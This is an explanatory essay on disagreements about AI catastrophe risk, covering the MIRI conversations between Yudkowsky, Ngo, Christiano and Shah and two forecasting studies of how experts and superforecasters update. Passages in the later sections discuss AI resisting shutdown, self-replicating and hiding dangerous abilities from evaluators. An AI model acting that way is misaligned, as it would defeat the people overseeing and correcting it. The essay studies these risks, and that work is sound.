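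Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions are so ordinary that people had already made them all. People want some things more than others, find some things more likely than others, and act on both. If a government bans one way of making money, people look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. In a world without evolution, creatures could just as well have loved rolling down hills, so the prediction is informative even though a critic may call it common sense. He added that we have only two examples of general intelligence at work, natural selection and human beings, that we have seen what both did, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

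Ngo thought Yudkowsky was too relaxed about his theory's lack of advance predictions. He argued that very clever people have often become attached to a theory because it fitted everything they already knew, and that testing predictions in advance is the best protection science has found against this. Ngo could have understood Yudkowsky calling the lack of predictions an unfortunate weakness, but Yudkowsky seemed to deny that it was even a warning sign. Yudkowsky replied that he would love to have such predictions, and would also love to have ten billion dollars. He compared his position to that of a man lost in a forest without a map, who works out which way is probably north and starts walking, though with less confidence than a map would give him.

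Yudkowsky was right that familiar facts can support a theory, because a fact's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether anyone knew it beforehand. But almost any theory of the mind would lead us to expect that people want some things more than others, so the likelihood ratio of that fact is close to 1. The Moon landings are better evidence, because they would be surprising if brains were bundles of separate skills. They support the claim that intelligence is general, though, and Ngo mainly doubted whether a very capable AI must also pursue goals in the world.

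Soares suggested that Ngo and Yudkowsky paraphrase each other. Yudkowsky said he would have more trouble than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and they moved on without trying. Soares suspected that they had just passed a large underlying crux about which conclusions different kinds of evidence can support. Later, Yudkowsky reasonably complained that Ngo had found an essay by another researcher, Paul Christiano, fairly persuasive without asking what *its* theories had predicted in advance.

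Yudkowsky and Ngo also drew different lessons from Covid. Yudkowsky expected governments to respond to advanced AI very incompetently, as American regulators had when they stopped hospitals from using their own virus tests. Ngo replied that many governments had also imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity, so they might restrict a dangerous technology even at enormous expense. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic, though he admitted he hadn't foreseen the lockdowns. Ngo said he wasn't predicting a wise response, only pointing out that Yudkowsky seemed to pick the gloomiest reading of the evidence.

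### What has happened to mathematics since

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, without killing everyone. This answers Ngo's question as he worded it, but Yudkowsky had given the same answer. Which systems solved the problems is more informative.

Ngo had in mind an AI that understood mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, more deeply than people do, but little else. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models that also work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ngo hoped that an AI might lose track of what it was doing after a few days, but this depended on nobody training it to keep going, and companies had strong reasons to train it that way. In this respect, Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars has held up well.

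Ngo's view of timing has held up better so far than Yudkowsky's. Soares described Yudkowsky as fairly confident that humanity would not pass slowly through a stage between shallow pattern-matchers and world-ending planners. Much of Ngo's hope depended on that stage, because people could use it to learn how to align AI in practice. When Ngo asked for the most impressive thing AI might do before the world ended, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with humanlike conversation, and Ngo was surprised that he didn't name something more advanced. AI has since gone far beyond that. We seem to be in something like Ngo's middle stage, though nobody knows how long it will last or whether people are using it well.

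Yudkowsky's doubts about GPT-3 are harder to judge. Later models of the same kind did the mathematics, so the approach went further than he suspected it would. But he had also said that a dangerous AI would probably have a dial that makes it more powerful, as chess programs do when they search further ahead, and that GPT-3 had no such dial. Developers have since added one by training models to spend more time thinking about harder problems.

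### Gradual or sudden?

By the end of the September sessions, Ngo thought the disagreement depended surprisingly heavily on how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano, who also works on alignment, then took over the debate. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives a readable account of his dispute with Yudkowsky. World output now takes about 25 years to double. Christiano expected it to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so people would see the transformation coming. He reasoned that before anyone builds an astonishing machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

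Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it suddenly had an overwhelming one. Regulators can delay driverless cars for years, but an AI would not need their approval to cause a catastrophe. He also returned to his favourite example from 2008: chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, so easy improvements remained unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then adds one and goes from selling nothing to selling millions overnight. Christiano expected few such leaps in AI because companies constantly look for profitable improvements.

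This is a good reply if companies know how to look for the leap. In a later thread by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why the history of invention should tell us much about whether there is an undiscovered method for reasoning as well as a human scientist on affordable computers. Such a method either exists or it doesn't, and Bensinger couldn't see why the modest impact of most past inventions should make its existence less likely.

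In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle their disagreement using EfficientZero, a program that had just learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. By one estimate, its predecessor would have needed four times as much. Yudkowsky thought this jump contradicted Christiano's view. Christiano guessed that the method had already improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, and said that too few people worked on the problem for a jump to be very surprising. He also thought it unfair to count isolated surprises without counting all the results that improved only modestly. Yudkowsky asked whether smooth progress on other unprofitable problems should then count in Christiano's favour. Christiano said that most things people work hard on do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance than keep arguing this way.

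So they looked for something to bet on. Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything in AI. Yudkowsky couldn't find an event that Christiano had strong views about, because whenever he suggested one, he heard that the present was too unlike the future Christiano was describing. They tried machine translation, but their forecasts for 2024 were much the same. According to Astral Codex Ten, one expected steady growth and the other expected steady growth until we all suddenly die, so the two worlds look identical until the last moment. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he had "mostly given up" on getting him to use his model, and again asked for predictions.

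A few months later they found a small disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which about the top 8% win gold (Epoch AI, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*). Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16% (terms quoted in Manifold's prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*). The bet, set out in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), was not for money. If Yudkowsky won, he would get one "bit" of credit, meaning that onlookers should double the odds they gave to his worldview over Christiano's, because the likelihood ratio was 16% divided by 8%. If no AI had won, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 92% divided by 84%, or about 1.1.

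Yudkowsky won the bet. OpenAI announced a gold-level score in July 2025 and, in a passage quoted by a reader on Redwood Research's blog, stressed that the system was a language model and not a specialised mathematics program. Both men had thought this result unlikely, but a Google system had already reached silver level the year before, so progress looks more like a fast climb than a sudden leap. The bet was still worth making, because Christiano had written beforehand that a Yudkowsky win would raise his probability of *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, which doubles the odds. Hardly anyone else in these conversations said so precisely what would change their mind.

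### The exchange with Shah

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at the AI company DeepMind, closed the series in November. According to MIRI, the subject was why alignment might carry over to new situations less readily than ability does. For instance, an AI might stay capable in circumstances its makers never tested but stop behaving well.

Yudkowsky and Shah got stuck on how to judge hopeful plans. Yudkowsky said that any consistent story about how an AI works inside will leave you less optimistic than a list of desirable features combined at will. He worried that people could learn this only from a kind of life experience that is hard to get. Shah said he didn't understand why this would be true of every reasonable story. In an open discussion that followed the logs, someone defending Yudkowsky's point compared such a list to asking for a number that is both even and odd. Each request sounds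 fine until you try to name the number. Shah replied that he did look for flaws in his own proposals, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about what they were.

Shah also described the future he hoped for, in which researchers find a way to align AI that takes few extra resources, nearly everyone adopts it, and regulation deals with the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to say that this would count as a pivotal act, and that it relied on a magically efficient solution we won't get in time. This disagreement is much clearer than the one about consequentialism, because research could show whether alignment is taking fewer extra resources over time.

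### Who changed their mind?

Nobody in the conversations reported a large change of mind. At the end of the September sessions, Ngo said he had a reasonable broad outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his own much. He expected to move somewhat toward Yudkowsky's after thinking it over, though probably not most of the way. In the open discussion in early 2022, he said Yudkowsky's basic intuitions were not too implausible but could not support such strong conclusions. He advised people to stop debating them. He thought it would be more productive to try to think from within Yudkowsky's worldview until they could derive its conclusions themselves, and then find better ways to explain it.

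Shah reported that Yudkowsky's argument about regulation had moved him somewhat towards expecting fewer AI products in use before dangerous systems arrive, but he wasn't sure that this affected his probability of catastrophe. He later said that changing that probability had never been one of his goals. He had wanted to learn how Yudkowsky thinks, because if he came to share Yudkowsky's view, he would have to change all his research. Gaining a new and convincing picture of AI would have been worth more to him than the rest of a year's work. He didn't get one, but he was confident that he could now state Yudkowsky's view much better than before.

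Christiano attributed the impasse partly to moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky think, and more to large differences in how they communicate. He still felt that Yudkowsky was overselling his way of thinking about the future. Yudkowsky once posted a chart he called "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Four years later he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so neither seems to have become more hopeful.

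Some observers got more out of the conversations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, thanked all three men and said he had learned several new things, including Ngo's point about how little information our genes can carry. Readers seem to have moved slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered their probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first to 69%, a drop of about four percentage points. In a simple survey run by a reader, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly for Christiano) to 9 (strongly for Yudkowsky). The respondents had chosen to follow a very long argument between specialists, so they may not be typical, but they apparently changed their minds more readily than the specialists did.

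## Did paying forecasters to persuade one another bring them together in 2022?

Christiano spent much of his debate with Yudkowsky asking for predictions they could compare. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the following year, everyone had to give numbers from the start, and they could earn money for accuracy as well as for useful arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on biological risks counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. (A companion post on AI, which the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, seems to have the two figures the wrong way round, since its own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters.)

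Ezra Karger, an economist who helped design the tournament, described it in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research had identified the superforecasters, found no systematic survey of existential risks. People kept citing a table of probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, but those were only Ord's own estimates. Other figures were hard to compare because "AI risk" could mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

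The organisers therefore spent about six months on definitions. They defined *extinction* as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and *catastrophe* as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The second term is broader than existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from every field, and revised their forecasts. The organisers merged these into teams containing both groups, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had one more chance to change its own. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as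 spending on AI.

### What the organisers paid for

For short-run questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and used a *proper scoring rule* to decide who would get them. Under such a rule, forecasters do best on average by stating exactly what they believe. A common version squares the error:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30.

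Paying forecasters once the outcome is known doesn't work for questions about 2100. Few people care about a ten-dollar bonus paid in 2100, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022), a paper from a few months before the tournament, proposed also scoring people on how well they predict one another's judgements.

On the long-run questions, participants therefore gave their own forecast, which earned them nothing, and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers rewarded accurate predictions of the two groups' answers, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. If you expect a group to be sensible but can't see its answer, your best guess should be close to what you think the evidence supports. This depends on the group, though, because someone predicting how a random New Yorker would answer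 a hard question might do best to say 50%.

The method had passed one test. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of asking the public to forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. People who predicted superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people who earned money for predicting the events themselves, and both groups were more accurate than people with no such incentive. It is unknown whether this holds for events decades away.

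Participants voted for the teammates whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the organisers gave the winners cash prizes for persuasion.

So nobody earned anything directly by changing their own forecast for 2100. A superforecaster who learned why AI researchers said 5% could earn money by predicting their answers well while leaving her own forecast at 0.1%. Of the four steps by which a reason passes between people, the payments rewarded putting it into words and understanding it, but did much less to make anyone give it weight.

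### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, at the start | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, at the end | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI, at the end | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war, at the end | 0.074% | 0.55% |
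| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at the end | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause, at the end | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, at the end | 9% | 20% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from AI fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. Both medians fell, but the experts' fell further. The experts' odds were about 13 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end, so a typical superforecaster would still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach the typical expert's view.

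If persuasion caused this change, it worked mainly in one direction. Karger thought the experts might instead have been reassured by news that more people were working on AI safety. The change was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but teammates who have talked for months don't make independent forecasts. Karger advised against putting much weight on the change.

He also reported some narrowing on extinction from any cause. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause, so this may largely be the same change counted twice. Nobody can measure movement on the main questions about biological risks. The tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers asked about engineered and natural pathogens only once, in a survey after the tournament. On the short-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late answer to compare.

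*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

### What they disagreed about

The two groups were fairly close on when AI would become powerful. The median expert expected a system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. They differed far more on how AI would affect the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

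After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had changed the economy just as profoundly. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the 20 or so AI experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive explain only a small part of the disagreement.

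Hadshar summarises the teams' written arguments. Participants with low estimates said that people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems, that regulation would work, and that AI might look for resources in space. They also pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, where an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Those with higher estimates replied that people would hand over control because doing so was efficient, that an AI might kill people to avoid being shut down, and that it might only need to succeed once. They suggested it could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or tiny robots.

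The point about remote places is a good argument against extinction, but it does little to rule out the death of a tenth of humanity. This may partly explain why the experts' final estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', while their estimate for catastrophe was less than six times as high.

Despite these differences, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

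### Why so little moved

The format was probably partly to blame. Participants argued in comment threads, mostly under anonymous usernames, in teams of about a dozen. One commented under the institute's announcement that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question and had to rely on their notes. This participant had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and gradually lost the motivation to continue. Another kept wanting to set up calls, and had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds.

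Karger read many of the discussions as they happened. Some were excellent, and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one type of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion. Discussions went better when someone pointed out a specific fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate would sometimes agree and change the forecast.

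But poor discussion can't be the whole explanation, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that even the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts. Many of the arguments the teams wrote up were also familiar to people who followed the subject. Hearing an argument you have already considered shouldn't change your credence, however well someone puts it. The institute ran its 2023 study partly to find out whether more time and closer contact would help.

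Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the group's median could fall without anyone changing their mind. Dropout could also hide persuasion if the people most open to new arguments left early. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes of view. He suspected that the people who left would not have changed their minds much, but this is hard to check.

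The experts were also an unusual group. About 500 people applied, and the organisers chose experts by their publications and work history. Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, so an expert arguing about AI with a superforecaster might well have worked on nuclear weapons or disease. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has long treated AI as a major danger. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy to join, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. The tournament may therefore have left out some of the people who disagreed most.

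One participant suggested that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". This is plausible, since people spent a stage with only their own group before they met the other side. A future tournament could test this by mixing some teams from the start.

The 2025 article by Karger and colleagues suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them soon. In support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts for AI.

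These participants could earn money by predicting the rest of the field correctly, so their overestimates are fairly good evidence that they did not understand it. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence of bias. Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary growth until a sudden disaster, so someone who agreed with him would honestly give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and an extreme one for 2100.

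### Are the small numbers real?

Some of the disagreement may also have been about how to use very small percentages. The members of the public surveyed by the institute at first gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' and experts' figures. Their median dropped to one in 30 million after the organisers showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events.

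In a follow-up, the organisers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. These people may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

The asteroid question gives some reason to trust the participants more than the public. Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same tiny probability for extinction from causes outside human control, where they could consult a long record of past events that they didn't have for AI. This suggests that experts don't exaggerate every risk, and that both groups can handle very small probabilities when they have good data.

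Participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Karger thought participants might disagree about how fragile the world is, though some may have expected AI to make the other dangers worse. If the disagreement comes from a difference in general outlook, months of argument about AI in particular might not change it.

### The forecasts that have come due

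By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check who had been right on them. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
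| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group did well, but the superforecasters did worse. The experts gave each of the four results between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. These results amount to much less than four separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four questions wrong. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, would therefore overstate the evidence.

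The experts were more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the experts may have understood AI better, or they may have expected fast progress in every field and been right about AI because progress there was fast.

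Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

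The institute had hoped that the short-run results would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks. Karger had expected an unclear result, because participants who disagreed greatly about the danger of AI had made surprisingly similar forecasts about the next few years. He compared this to standing at the start of a curve that might stay flat or rise exponentially, where the two look much the same.

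The AI experts with the top fifth of reciprocal scores put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole, but there were only five people in that group. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. People who assume that others think much as they do will score badly if their own view is unusual, even if it is correct.

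The next questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on how soon such AI arrives. But the survey after the tournament suggests that superforecasters could accept its arrival and still think extinction very unlikely.

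## What happened when sceptics and concerned experts spent eight weeks on the question in 2023?

After the slow comment threads of the 2022 tournament, the institute wanted a project in which fewer participants would each give more time and talk regularly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the resulting project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

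The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. To find eleven concerned participants, the organisers asked for suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely. They chose AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the risk above 10%.

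Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI takes control and leaves billions of people alive would not count.

The work ran through April and May. The sceptics read a series of essays that make the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants from both groups explained their forecasts on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led most of these calls and stepped in when a forum thread turned combative. The sceptics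 spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group, partly because the sceptics had more to read.

### Two ways to measure the movement

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to about 19.9.

The fall looks much smaller in odds. The groups started at 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, a factor of 333, and ended at 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, a factor of 208. We can measure the distance by how many times the sceptics' odds would have to double to match the other group's:

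log₂ 333 ≈ 8.4 doublings at the start

log₂ 208 ≈ 7.7 doublings at the end

On this scale, the gap shrank by only about 8%. This is a better measure of how much persuasion was still needed, because the percentage-point figure almost entirely reflects the drop in the concerned group's estimate.

Even this may be too generous. The median of the concerned group's eleven forecasts is one person's forecast, and the same participant was in the middle both times. The median fell from 25% to 20% because important people had begun to take the risk more seriously than this participant had expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and politicians and the public were starting to react. The sceptics' mean, unlike their median, moved away from the concerned group, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

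Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy or public attention as the reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another credited the discussions, which had made it seem more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone. That lowers the probability of catastrophe as the organisers defined it.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Some of the increases were responses to other people's opinions. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, and another raised theirs partly because AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton were worried. A third sceptic became more worried about instrumental convergence after discussing it, but later lowered their overall forecast because they expected regulation to slow the technology.

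The groups were less uniform than their medians suggest. By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group put the risk at 2.4%, and the most worried sceptic put it at 2%.

Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run new studies together, whereas the 2023 participants were arguing about events decades away.

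### Could each side state the other's case?

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The groups might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen later on, or about matters well beyond AI.

At the end of the project, the organisers tested participants' understanding by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case in much the same way. The sceptics also summarised the concerned side's arguments correctly, saying that alignment is a hard technical problem, that AI was improving faster than predicted, and that competition could make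 developers careless.

However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the group's own list, that humanity's *survival* would require many things to go right. The omission was important because this argument is the mirror image of the sceptics' own first argument.

The test also has a weakness. The organisers compiled each list from several people's answers, so a group could pass even if few of its members could state the whole case. Some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems about right. It is still far better evidence than the earlier exchanges provide. It suggests that participants mostly understood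 the other side's arguments but gave them little weight.

### What would each side want to know by 2030?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each, and four that got about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and their credence in catastrophe if it was. These two numbers fix a third, their credence if the answer is no, because of a rule that any consistent set of beliefs must obey:

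credence now = (chance of yes × credence if yes) + (chance of no × credence if no)

The organisers then calculated each question's *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the risk of catastrophe from the answer. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's notes to its code, a participant with the alias Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Her estimate would stay the same whether or not AI turned out to be behind the worst cyberattacks of the decade, so that question's value of information for her is zero.

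If the answer would change a person's credence, its value depends on the size of the change and how likely it is:

value of information = chance of yes × D(credence if yes, credence now) + chance of no × D(credence if no, credence now)

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here D is how much a forecaster can expect her score to improve if she replaces an old credence, q, with a better one, p. The score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

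Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, so the value of information is about 0.0045. Learning from an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 0.217. The question is worth about 2% as much as the oracle, which makes it a good question by this study's standards.

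The table shows some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row can combine answers from different people.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
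| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 20.9% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Top superforecasters think technology that could kill everyone will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
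| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The sceptics' most informative questions did not overlap with the concerned group's, except that both groups cared whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and about AI acting on its own in the real world. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view.

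Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would learn anything about AI risk from US economic growth averaging over 4% a year, even though people often treat fast growth as a sign that powerful AI has arrived. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and risk, and some noted that the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

These forecasts are shaky. The organisers asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. Concerned participants' median credence in catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which is lower than their initial forecast. They also tended to say that particular new policies would barely change their minds, but several then lowered their forecasts because policymakers had started paying attention.

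### The best crux

To find questions that might bring the groups together, the organisers calculated the *value of discrimination*. This is how far apart two people are now, minus how far apart they can expect to be once they know the answer:

value of discrimination = gap now − (chance of yes × gap if yes + chance of no × gap if no)

The score is positive if the two people can expect to end up closer together, and negative if further apart. The organisers measured the gap with the same logarithmic formula as before, applied in both directions. For the probability of a yes, they used a value between the two people's estimates.

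The best question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 would converge more on this question than on any other due by 2030.

The organisers describe a typical pair, using the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael put it at 22.9%.

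| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought a yes had a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined into about 22%. On the logarithmic scale, the pair can expect their disagreement to shrink by 5.35%. (Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% of 22.7. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives a fall of about 1 point.)

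If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more. They can expect to converge only because evaluators probably won't find them, which would make Yael worry a little less. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to such a finding, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

Participants also disagreed about what a yes would imply about the risk. Kim, a sceptic, would raise their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that spreads like a computer virus would be frightening even if most other AIs were safe. Ume, one of the most worried people in the study, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a clever AI with bad goals would hide these abilities from its testers, so one that showed them openly would probably be friendly.

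People may also have had different events in mind. Someone who expects dangerous AI will imagine a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may imagine a result that meets the criteria only on a technicality. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found the wording about shutdown ambiguous, and thought that on one reading the AI would have to do something that would take a team of human engineers.

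### Why no question could close most of the gap

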